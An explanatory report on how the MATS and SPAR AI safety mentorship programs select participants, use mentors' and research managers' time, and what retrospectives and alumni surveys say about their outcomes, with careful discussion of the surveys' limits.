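# The MATS mentorship model and what program retrospectives report about it

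## How MATS, SPAR and similar programs work

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, called mentors, who supervise them on a project for about three months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, follows the same pattern part-time and online. MATS used to call its participants scholars and now calls them fellows, while SPAR calls them mentees.

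AI safety research studies how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The work ranges from experiments on language models to mathematics and policy analysis. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues estimated in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so a newcomer has few possible supervisors and often knows none of them. When the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group, recruited for MATS in 2022, its organizers argued that many capable people stayed out of the field because they lacked the contacts to find a mentor, had no peers to discuss research with, or could not afford the financial risk. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) noted that university groups running their own small research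 programs also had difficulty getting mentors to oversee the projects.

### Origins and theory of change

MATS has supported researchers since late 2021, at first as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) under the name SERI MATS. The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 participants and 7 mentors and spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, California. The program added a period in London for the third cohort, which Open Philanthropy supported with a $245,000 grant. By autumn 2023 MATS was recruiting without "SERI" in its name. It is now an independent charity, and 631 people have participated to date, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

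MATS first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and later for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The online profile of Ryan Kidd, the chief executive and co-founder, now gives the name as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, as does the Alignment Forum's page *SERI MATS*. MATS's home page lists alignment, transparency, and security as its fields of work but does not spell out the acronym.

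In April 2022, SERI published the original theory of change for MATS, an account of how the program's activities should lead to its goal. The organizers considered alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field had not settled on its basic methods, so they wanted to back many research agendas that would not fail together. They believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn such research, and that for many people a reading course alone was worse. Newcomers would begin on the mentor's agenda, where they could be useful as assistants, and later move to their own ideas. Because the organizers regarded mentors' time as the scarcest resource, they designed a "mentor-centered" program that adapted its structure to mentors' preferences and selected applicants strictly. They presented all of this as belief and gave no data comparing mentorship with other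 kinds of training.

Later versions added a description of the researcher MATS hopes to produce. Rocket and colleagues say this researcher has depth, breadth and taste. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new work in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations and agendas, knowledge of tools from different disciplines, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is judgment about which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, and when to abandon a line of work.

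### One cohort from start to finish

MATS staff describe and evaluate their own cohorts in reports called retrospectives, which rely heavily on surveys of participants and mentors. The reports often give a net promoter score, which is the share of respondents who rate their willingness to recommend the program at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the share who answer 6 or below. Staff also ask about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the program.

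The retrospective for Winter 2023-24, the fifth cohort, covers 63 scholars. Rocket and colleagues count 20 mentors in their introduction but list 23 later. MATS's executives chose the mentors first, largely by how much they expected each research agenda to reduce catastrophic risk. They then gave each mentor a limited number of places, because funding could not cover every scholar the mentors wanted. Scholars were selected to each mentor's specification. A mentor or small team of mentors, together with the scholars they choose, is called a stream. Rocket and colleagues defend choosing mentors first mainly because mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Funding was another reason, since the size of a cohort depended on funders, whose enthusiasm depended partly on who the mentors were.

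Training differed by stream. Scholars hoping to work with Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, took a remote course of about a month before the main program. For everyone else, MATS dropped its earlier preparatory course and held weekly discussions of AI safety strategy during the first seven weeks in Berkeley. The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions, and about half of scholars would have preferred fewer. MATS decided to make them opt-in for the next cohort.

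The research phase, the main part of the program, ran for ten weeks from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Most scholars worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley that served as both office and housing, while five worked entirely remotely. Mentors met their scholars at least once a week. Most scholars also met a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks scholars' projects and reports to the mentor.

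Halfway through, every scholar had to submit a research plan describing the danger that motivated the work, a theory of change for reducing it, and a schedule of activities and outputs. Ten former scholars graded the plans out of 100, with 20 points available for the account of the danger and 40 for each of the other two parts. The median score was 76. Many scholars reused parts of their plans in grant applications. The phase ended with a two-day symposium where scholars gave ten-minute talks to their peers and to researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area.

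In the extension phase that followed, from 1 April to 19 July, selected scholars continued their projects with less supervision. Fifty scholars applied, and MATS accepted 36 (72%) based on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades and any independent funding the scholars had won. MATS treated this funding as a second opinion on the research. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded 30 of the 42 scholars who applied to it for the extension.

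According to the MATS retrospective on the extension, scholars from this cohort who continued generally felt that they had only just built momentum by the end of the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. The extension has since become a large part of the program, making up about 60% of the time fellows spend in it, by MATS's January 2026 estimate. "Three months" therefore describes only the portion that every participant completes.

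### Terms of the 2026 cohorts

MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer cohort, which was planned as the largest to date. Fellows work 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London, with remote places decided case by case. They can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor. MATS provides meals, travel, and housing, or a housing stipend in London.

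Funding differs between MATS cohorts. MATS announced summer funding as totals for the whole program, but gave monthly rates for autumn and Winter 2027. Applications for Winter 2027 were open until September 2026.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks, June to August | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, 28 September to 4 December | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
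| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks |

Compute here means paid access to processors and AI models for experiments. For comparison, scholars in Winter 2023-24 received $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour. MATS had cut the rate from $40 after Rocket and colleagues surveyed former scholars and found that they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% for nothing. They acknowledged that the survey could not include people who had stayed away because of the pay. The cut allowed MATS to accept about 18 more scholars.

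Applicants choose among seven tracks, or broad research areas. The empirical track covers experiments on AI models. The others are theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and a track for people founding organizations; MATS introduced the last two in autumn 2026. Each track contains several streams, which vary widely in how much freedom they give fellows. In a summer 2026 stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, for example, the mentors assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellows. In the "megastream", a coalition of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, fellows had a choice of projects. MATS describes a session in which dozens of researchers pitch projects to fellows, who then have about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences.

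The extension now lasts 6 to 12 months, and those accepted receive $7,680 a month for living costs and housing. MATS's pages give slightly different figures for how many people continue. The summer page gives about 80% of those who apply for the extension, the autumn announcement over 80% of all fellows, and the January description about 75% of all fellows.

### How MATS selects scholars

In Winter 2023-24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any one applicant's chances. The overall rate was similar the previous summer. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 69 acceptances from 461 applicants, and one mentor who accepted nobody because no application met the required standard.

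Mentors wrote their own entry tasks, and many were demanding. David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. He then admitted 30 trainees to a preparatory course that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and kept 10 of them, mainly based on the sprint. Successful pairs continued their projects in Berkeley.

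Rocket and colleagues give two reasons for such strictness. They believe the value of scholars' future work varies so widely that most of the program's effect comes from a few exceptional people. Mentor time and money are also short, so accepting one person means turning away another. They repeat a line from the 2022 theory of change: "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." The argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether an application can reveal who the exceptional people are.

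Until 2025 each stream ran its own selection, and the application page for Nanda's stream warned that the process was not standardized. Review became partly central in the next cohort and fully central for Summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. These details come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026 and published on a standalone website. It uses anonymized application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts and gives advice on selection for autumn 2026, which suggests that the writer had access to MATS's internal data. But MATS's admissions pages do not mention the analysis, and it is unconfirmed whether MATS endorses it. Its outline of the process agrees with MATS's own descriptions, but it contains small errors, such as saying that the summer program had "just started" weeks before it opened in June. Its numbers deserve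 more caution than those in a signed retrospective.

According to the analysis, a large language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against set criteria. For the empirical track the score was

total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

where technical execution was itself half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Research experience counted in full if it bore directly on the chosen streams, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant. About 600 people went on to apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. The central review thus decided whom the mentors would see, and the mentors still decided whom they wanted.

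The analyst also tested whether selection predicts performance, using three earlier cohorts, from Winter 2024-25 to Winter 2025-26. The first test used scores from CodeSignal, a commercial programming exam. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But fellows' scores bore almost no relation to their mentors' ratings of them, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 among 57, 70 and 71 fellows, respectively.

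The exam may still be useful. Ratings exist only for people who were admitted, most of whom had passed the same filter, and an exam can screen out weak programmers without separating the strong ones from each other. Someone admitted despite a low score probably had other strengths, which would weaken the correlation further. The groups are also small enough for chance to move each figure by about 0.25 in either direction. However, the result does undermine using small score differences to choose between good candidates. MATS has kept some form of coding test. The Winter 2027 admissions page describes a three-to-five-hour assessment for the empirical track.

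*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* ran a broader test, combining the exam with education, background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. Together these features explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings among 57 fellows, 34% among 67 and 26% among 55. The analyst summarizes this as under 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. The figures probably overstate how well the application predicts ratings, because the analyst fitted and scored the model on the same people. Seven random features would, on average, appear to explain about 13% of the variation among 55 people.

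Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. Mentors rated fellows on four separate qualities, but the scores moved together so closely that the analyst treats them as roughly one overall impression. The gaps in what applications predict may come partly from noise in that impression and partly from circumstances that no application contains, such as how well the project turned out or how well mentor and fellow got on. The analyst concludes that applications can identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If that is right, strict selection protects mentors' time but is a poor way to find the few exceptional people who, on MATS's theory, matter most. Nanda's sprint may do better because it involves two weeks of actual research, but the analysis leaves his stream out of its comparisons between streams.

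### SPAR and other programs

SPAR began with a lower bar than MATS for both mentors and participants. BASIS organized it at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2023, borrowing the name and much of the design from a program at Stanford. Twelve researchers supervised 38 participants chosen from 96 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 40%. BASIS explicitly contrasted SPAR with SERI MATS, where well-established researchers usually led the streams. It believed that graduate students and some MATS scholars could mentor teams of undergraduates well if they had an exciting project and were willing to give guidance. Mentors decided how many participants to take and how to choose them.

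SPAR became an intercollegiate program later in 2023, and the nonprofit Kairos now runs it. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from AI companies, research institutes and universities. It does not require research experience, and SPAR says many successful mentees have had none. MATS recommends SPAR to people who want to strengthen a future application, so the two programs partly serve the same people at different stages.

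| | MATS, Summer 2026 | SPAR, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 a week for 12 weeks | Typically 5 to 20 a week for three months |
| Pay | $15,000, plus housing and meals | No stipend |
| Place | Berkeley or London, remote by exception | Remote |
| Who may mentor | Researchers whom MATS selects, mostly established | Experienced researchers; graduate students eligible from the start |

Other programs combine these features differently. In 2025, AI Safety Camp ran part-time online teams, each built around a project leader's proposal. Pivotal and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which specializes in policy, paid full-time fellows to work in London that year. Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, ran its Astra Fellowship alongside MATS in Winter 2023-24. Rocket and colleagues note that Astra adopted the same hourly stipend as MATS.

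A light format has drawbacks. In the first SPAR round, the organizers spent little time overseeing projects once the semester was under way, whereas the organizers of a similar Oxford program helped assign tasks. BASIS acknowledged afterwards that this had left it less able to notice when a project was going off track. One organizer did most of the administration, and because the program had no funding in place, it could not promptly reimburse participants for computing costs.

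## What mentoring costs mentors, and what research managers take over

### How many hours mentors spend

In Winter 2023-24, MATS scholars estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. Rocket and colleagues report a median of 2.0 hours and a mean of 3.0, which suggests that a minority of scholars got considerably more of their mentor's time than the rest. In the previous cohort, Rocket and colleagues had found two distinct groups of mentors, with one group spending much more time with scholars than the other.

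Figures for later cohorts come mostly from what mentors told applicants to expect. MATS's summer 2026 stream descriptions usually offer an hour a week, the program's stated minimum. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit working on the theory of neural networks, two or three hours is "not uncommon". Alex Turner offers each of his scholars about 45 minutes one-on-one every week, plus a team lunch and occasional extra meetings, and contrasts this with a half-hour call from a remote mentor. *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, by a member of MATS's London staff, gives half an hour as the default, so practice probably varies more than the official terms suggest.

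For early 2026, Nanda planned a 90-minute weekly check-in with each pair of scholars, or about six hours a week for eight scholars. He has supervised about 60 MATS scholars, and his MATS profile includes a joke that he has spent "far too much time" on the program's scholars.

SPAR's *Mentor*, a listing with a July 2025 deadline, puts a mentor's total commitment at 2 to 10 hours a week, while SPAR's call for mentors for its autumn 2025 round puts it at 2 to 15. The total depends on how many mentees the mentor takes and how closely they supervise them. SPAR staff handle the administration and help screen applicants if needed. Mentors can drop the project after seeing who has applied.

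The winter survey allows a rough estimate of the total for MATS:

63 scholars × 3.0 hours × 10 weeks = 1,890 hours.

This is about 82 hours for each of 23 mentors, or one working day a week. It is about 95 hours each using the retrospective's lower count of 20 mentors.

The estimate is too high wherever scholars shared a meeting, because it counts that meeting once for each scholar. In one summer 2026 stream, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, the mentor planned to meet each fellow alone for an hour a week and the whole group for two hours. Three fellows would report a total of nine hours a week, but the mentor would have spent only five.

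In other ways the estimate is too low, because it leaves out selecting scholars, reading drafts and thinking about the projects. In the winter round, MATS could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors read every application to decide who should take a test. One mentor, who knew an applicant personally, scored every applicant on a spreadsheet to avoid bias and found this took a lot of time for little benefit. Mentors' colleagues contribute time too. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center can expect to spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

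### What mentors give up and what they gain

Most of this time comes out of research. According to Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors said that spending time on an additional scholar would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for their other scholars. Asked about a winter without MATS, 74% said they would have worked more on the same projects they pursued outside the program, and 26% said they would have spent some time on projects they could not fit in.

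These answers show what mentoring displaced, but not how much was lost. Some mentors would otherwise have mentored for another program, so for them the choice was partly between two groups of newcomers. The cohort was also so small that one mentor's answer could move each percentage by about five points. Still, mentors' time is scarce. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that AI safety organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors.

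In return, the benefits mentors reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, and advancing AI safety or their own projects. On average, they estimated that the winter program had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. One mentor expected to take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two, and thought the experience had mattered more than the research output. Another said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods would not have happened without the program. Vanessa Kosoy reported that an earlier cohort had led to a hire for her research agenda.

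The main disappointment was progress on mentors' own agendas, which many fewer mentors reported than had hoped for. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to the high expectations of first-time mentors (16 of the 23) and the limits of a ten-week program. The program's short length is a plausible cause, given how unfinished extension scholars' projects were when it ended.

The research benefits may therefore arrive later. One mentor's best example was an earlier cohort's work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change its behavior. Turner lists this work first among his stream's achievements. Mentors were generally positive about the program, rating their likelihood of recommending it at 8.2 out of 10, but their net promoter score of +37 was half the scholars' +74.

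### From confidential coaching to research management

Much of the help scholars need does not require an expert in their subject. MATS first provided this help through Scholar Support, an optional coaching service. Rocket and colleagues report that in Summer 2023, five coaches advised scholars on planning, productivity, careers and communication. Of the 60 scholars, 49 booked at least one meeting. The meetings took 160 hours, and ten scholars used half of that time.

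The coaches did not tell mentors what scholars said to them. Mentors help decide who enters the extension phase and may also advise funders, so a scholar who admits to a mentor that they are stuck takes a risk. Confidentiality let scholars discuss a weakness without revealing it to an evaluator.

However, the rule also kept mentors from learning about problems they could have solved. Coaches often lacked a clear picture of the mentor's goals, which could change during the program. Two scholars with the same mentor might see different coaches, which made it hard for anyone to notice a problem they shared. Rocket and colleagues concluded that strict confidentiality plausibly left "too much value on the table". As a compromise, a reader of their report suggested giving mentors anonymized figures on how often scholars faced particular problems.

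During the autumn 2023 extension, MATS's London coordinator and the mentor Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a more direct arrangement, which became research management. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars to ask about progress, the main obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a weekly report for him. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished he had started sooner. This was the view of one mentor, who had helped run the pilot, but MATS made research management its main form of support that winter.

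The reports changed how some mentors worked. One switched from group to individual meetings after learning from the research manager that scholars wanted them. Another could use the next meeting to deal with small problems that would otherwise have surfaced much later or not at all. This mentor also saved time because the research manager knew what MATS expected in scholars' written assignments and helped structure them.

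Scholars lost the guarantee that their coach would tell the mentor nothing, though some protection remains. MATS planned to share summaries only with scholars' consent. In *About my Job*, an account of the role in 2025, a London research manager describes removing sensitive material from notes for mentors. Scholars in Winter 2023-24 could also take conflicts and emotional difficulties to a community manager, whose work MATS tried to separate from evaluation. Rocket and colleagues argue that research management makes help easier to get because everyone receives it without asking. But admitting a problem to someone who reports to the mentor is still risky, and satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal what scholars chose not to mention.

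Research managers now meet most fellows and mentors weekly, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. *About my Job* puts the time for each scholar at about 30 minutes in the meeting and 60 minutes afterwards on tasks such as commenting on drafts, helping with grant applications and sorting out logistics. The job can also involve work closer to research, such as giving feedback on papers and joining a research team in a supporting role, according to MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager*.

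A commenter on the winter retrospective argued that scholars should learn to report to their mentors themselves, because managing the relationship with a supervisor is among the most important soft skills in research. The commenter suggested that research managers gradually move from writing the reports to helping scholars write them. Someone replying from MATS's side agreed that the skill matters but said that scholars had too little time in the ten-week program, and suggested a late workshop or the extension phase instead. Another research manager had let scholars edit the reports before they went to Perez, which gives scholars some practice with little extra work. They disagree mainly about timing, and the program's short length gives MATS a reason to put the research first.

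### How much mentor time the service saves

MATS evaluated both services by asking people how many productive hours they gained and how large a grant they would have accepted instead of the support. Means appear first, with medians in brackets.

| | Scholar Support, Summer 2023: scholars | Research management, Winter 2023-24: scholars | Research management, Winter 2023-24: mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
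| Period | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Productive hours gained | 22 (8) | 21 (10) | 8.9 (4) |
| Equivalent grant | $3,705 ($750) | $1,711 ($1,000) | $5,900 ($3,000) |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |

The median scholar gained about an hour a week under either system. Medians are the better comparison because the summer mean for the equivalent grant includes one answer of $40,000. Scholars thus seem to have done about as well as before, while mentors gained a new service. All of these figures are people's guesses about how they would have managed without support, and there is no comparison group to check them against.

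In the winter cohort, scholars gained a total of 1,200 hours and mentors only 130. The mean saving of 8.9 hours is about 11% of a mentor's estimated 82 hours of communication. A scholar with the average amount of contact took 30 hours of a mentor's time over the ten weeks, so the mean saving is less than a third of what another scholar would need. Three or four mentors would have to pool their savings to take on one more scholar, or seven or eight at the median saving of four hours. If scholars always met their mentors in pairs, each would take 15 hours, and two mentors with the mean saving could take on another scholar.

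These savings might not produce more places, because mentors might prefer to spend the time on their own research. Funding also limited places more than mentors' time did that winter. Rocket and colleagues expected research management to increase the number of scholars per mentor only when better funding allowed more mentors to take as many as they wanted.

Research managers save mentors little time directly, partly because they do much work that mentors would otherwise not do. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the same value, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have provided better support in the research manager's place.

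The stronger case for research management is therefore that it helps each scholar do more research. In a later MATS recruitment post, senior research manager Daniel Filan wrote that scholars on average believed they got 18% more done because of the service. With about six scholars per research manager, the gain would be 6 × 0.18 = 1.08, roughly the output of one extra scholar who needs no mentor. Filan considered it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers could be taken at face value. The winter cohort's mean estimate of 14% would give 0.84 of a scholar, and its median of 10% would give 0.6.

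Research managers could also increase mentors' capacity by making shorter meetings workable, since a scholar who arrives with a clear account of the week's results and the decisions to be made can use half an hour well. MATS found in its report on the 2024 extension that research management was more helpful there than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved and scholars more independent. MATS based this finding on staff interviews and surveys of 16 and 18 scholars, some of whom needed little support or were unsure how to use it.

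But mentors can reduce their involvement only so far. Although a research manager can notice that a project is stuck, the scholar may still need an expert to explain why. In 2024, MATS surveyed 72 former scholars from its first four programs and reported that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. One winter scholar with a remote mentor described doing the project largely without the mentor's help, with meetings in the final weeks that lasted 20 to 30 minutes and were spent mostly on updates.

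Expanding research management also requires suitable staff. *Why AI Safety Researchers Should Consider a Contract* (May 2026) reports Kidd's statement that the field is bottlenecked on research managers, and urges researchers to take the job temporarily. In Winter 2023-24, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience, and MATS made such experience a key factor in hiring. The people best suited to the job may therefore be researchers, who would have to put their own work on hold to do it.

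## What happened to participants, and how much the programs caused

### Satisfaction and self-rated skill

Participants rate MATS highly. Rocket and colleagues report that scholars in Winter 2023-24 rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.2 out of 10 on average. The average the previous summer was 8.9, and nobody answered below 6. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported an average of 9.4 and a median of 10 for its most recent program. These scores suggest that few people regretted taking part, but people can enjoy a program that does little for their research or careers.

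Of the winter scholars who answered, 38% chose mentorship as the most valuable element and about 31% chose their peers. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 82% considered their peers either the most valuable part or a significant part of the program's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The relative value of mentors and peers may depend on whom scholars already knew. In Summer 2023, scholars who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization attributed more of the program's value to their mentors. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these scholars had less to gain from meeting other people in the field.

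The winter scholars also rated their own abilities on ten-point scales at the start and end of the program. The average gains were 1.93 points for knowledge of the main alignment organizations' agendas, 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste, and 1.25 for understanding how their work might reduce risk. On the research taste scale, 5 describes someone who notices when they are stuck but may not find a better direction, and 8 describes someone who can usually find and pursue good directions alone. The average gain in research taste was a little under half the difference between those two levels.

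Some scholars rated themselves lower at the end. They could not see their first answers, so part of the change is noise, and some may have discovered how much they did not know. A former participant who commented on the summer report suggested that knowledge can actually decline, because MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas and read less about the rest. The averages also have no comparison group, and most people who spend ten weeks on full-time research probably improve, with or without MATS.

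Two other changes are easier to connect to the program. The median winter scholar gained five professional contacts and five potential collaborators. Remote scholars reported smaller increases, which is consistent with meeting people in Berkeley having helped, but only five scholars were remote throughout. Scholars also became more confident in writing grant proposals, with 69% feeling unconfident or very unconfident at the start and 82% feeling confident or very confident by the end. The Long-Term Future Fund approved most of their applications, which suggests that this confidence was justified.

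### Mentors' forecasts

Mentors can judge scholars against other researchers they have worked with. In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked them what each scholar was likely to be able to achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Mentors assessed 56 scholars, with these results:

| Outcome within a year | Scholars whom mentors thought capable of it |
|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 (77%) |
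| Job offer from an AI lab's safety team | 23 (41%) |
| Founding a new AI safety research organization | 9 (16%) |

These are opinions about ability, so they do not account for how many jobs exist or what scholars choose to do. Mentors may also be generous, since they tended to rate scholars' skills higher than the scholars rated themselves.

Readers raised a similar concern about the Summer 2023 report, in which mentors rated their enthusiasm for a scholar's continued research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars. One reader said people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure might mean only that 6% of scholars had failed. MATS replied that its scale defined 5 as "on the fence" and 10 as being very disappointed if the research stopped, and that mentors had given 28% of projects a 9 and 18% a 10. Another reader answered that people inflate their scores even when a scale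 defines the middle. However, a MATS mentor said they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad about giving higher scores unless they were obviously justified.

If mentors use the scale so differently, an average of their scores is not very informative, and a cutoff of 7 is even less so. Rocket and colleagues warn that each mentor has their own standards. The share of 9s and 10s, at 46%, is more informative because both the sceptical readers and the cautious mentor would take such scores as real enthusiasm.

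### Papers and jobs

The Spring 2024 extension allows a partial check on the winter forecasts because its 36 participants came from the winter cohort. MATS reports that about 75% of them published their research in some form, including blog posts and code as well as papers. In the summary of its report, MATS says that conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published, or about 43% of all extension scholars, but later in the report it says that about 57% of all extension scholars published a peer-reviewed paper. Out of 36 people, that would be roughly 15 scholars by the first account and 21 by the second. MATS does not say how many people either percentage covers. It received 16 answers to a survey at the end of the extension and 18 to a follow-up about five months later.

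Of those 18, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. MATS described the three as "a partial failure" of its preparation for life after the program and planned more career coaching. A third of the respondents were doing independent research, and 22% were pursuing PhDs. One had co-founded a research organization, Decode Research.

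Jobs at leading AI companies proved harder to get than the mentors' forecasts might suggest. Many scholars wanted one, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so within half a year. One person did join such a company, in a technical role outside safety. These results don't contradict the forecasts, which covered the whole winter cohort and were about ability rather than hiring. The follow-up covered only scholars in the extension, half of whom did not respond, so it may have missed people who found a job straight after the main program.

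The largest set of individual results comes from the 2024 alumni survey. It covered participants from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. These categories include safety jobs at AI companies. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

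MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), then corrected this to 1.4%. The original figure represented five people. Two of them were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the program before Winter 2023-24. Two more had answered in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its data. Removing these four left one person out of 72. Including the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered that misleading because it would leave out other alumni who had also answered late.

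The capabilities label is also imprecise. According to MATS, the three eligible alumni described their jobs as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and work on safety-related startups at an incubator. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Only the second description is plainly capabilities work with no mention of safety, and people disagree about whether jobs at AI companies are a good result at all.

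### What non-response could hide

A correction of a few points matters much less than the 54% of alumni who did not answer. The possible range follows from MATS's own figures:

72 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 157 alumni in total, so about 85 did not answer

0.78 × 72 ≈ 56 respondents working on alignment

Lowest possible share: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

Highest possible share: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

Neither extreme is likely. If half of the people who did not answer were working on alignment, the true share would be about 63%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%. By the same arithmetic, the share working full-time on AI safety for the extension could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

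A later survey has the same weakness. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 people answered MATS's alumni survey, which covered every cohort up to that summer. According to an unsigned analysis of the answers, participation was voluntary and the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. A few months later, MATS counted 446 participants to date, so the response rate may have been below 30%.

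MATS seems not to have published a full retrospective of any cohort since Summer 2024. Its recent results appear mainly as totals in calls for applications:

| Call for applications | Deadline | Participants to date | Share working in AI safety or security | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 18 January 2026 | 446 | About 80% of alumni | 150+ | 7,400+ |
| Autumn 2026 | 7 June 2026 | 527 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | 200+ | 12,300+ |
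| Winter 2027 | 6 September 2026 | 631 | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ |

The drop from 80% to 75% may reflect a change in who was counted rather than people leaving the field. In its autumn call, MATS counted only people who had graduated before 2025. In the winter call, it added the 2025 graduates, who had had less time to find work. If the share among the older group was still 80%, the share among the 2025 graduates must have been below 75%. MATS does not say how many people either percentage covers. If the winter figure covers close to the 446 people counted in January, 75% would be about 335 people.

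How MATS obtained these percentages matters more than the difference between them. When asked about the 2024 survey, MATS said it was separately researching where each former scholar worked, mostly from public information. Such research can include people who never answer surveys. If the recent figures come from it, they are much stronger evidence than the survey and suggest that the 2024 non-respondents had not left the field in large numbers. But in its calls for applications, MATS does not describe its method or explain how it classifies people it cannot trace.

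According to all three calls, about 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety startup, and in the last two this figure refers to startups that are still active. Alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives in total. The publication record is the easiest of these results to verify, since papers and citations are public. MATS now lists an h-index of 59, which means that at least 59 of its papers have 59 or more citations each. But citations accumulate over time, and a paper that a newcomer writes with a well-known mentor may get much of its attention because of the mentor.

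There is less evidence about other programs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Christopher Clay examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and Pivotal. He found that people from the average fellowship stayed in AI safety at about the same rate as people from MATS, and that most of those still in the field worked at nonprofits. Clay calls these results directional. He produced them quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of who counted as working in AI safety, and he could include only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. The sample probably over-represents people who stayed, since those who left the field have less reason to list it.

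### Would they have entered the field anyway?

If 75% of alumni work in AI safety, the effect of MATS is the difference between that figure and the share who would work in the field without the program. Many scholars were already heading into the field. When asked what they would most likely have done in the winter of 2023-24 without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, 21% said work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said classes. So for up to 37% of the cohort, the program changed the conditions of their research that winter but not their choice of field.

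Those conditions may matter a great deal. Without MATS, one scholar expected to do similar work "more independently and with less mentorship", and another from the summer cohort would have worked remotely with the same mentor, in what they considered a much worse environment. In Summer 2023, 17 of the 60 scholars answered an optional question comparing MATS with their alternative plans. Nine said they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully without MATS, and eight said much less usefully.

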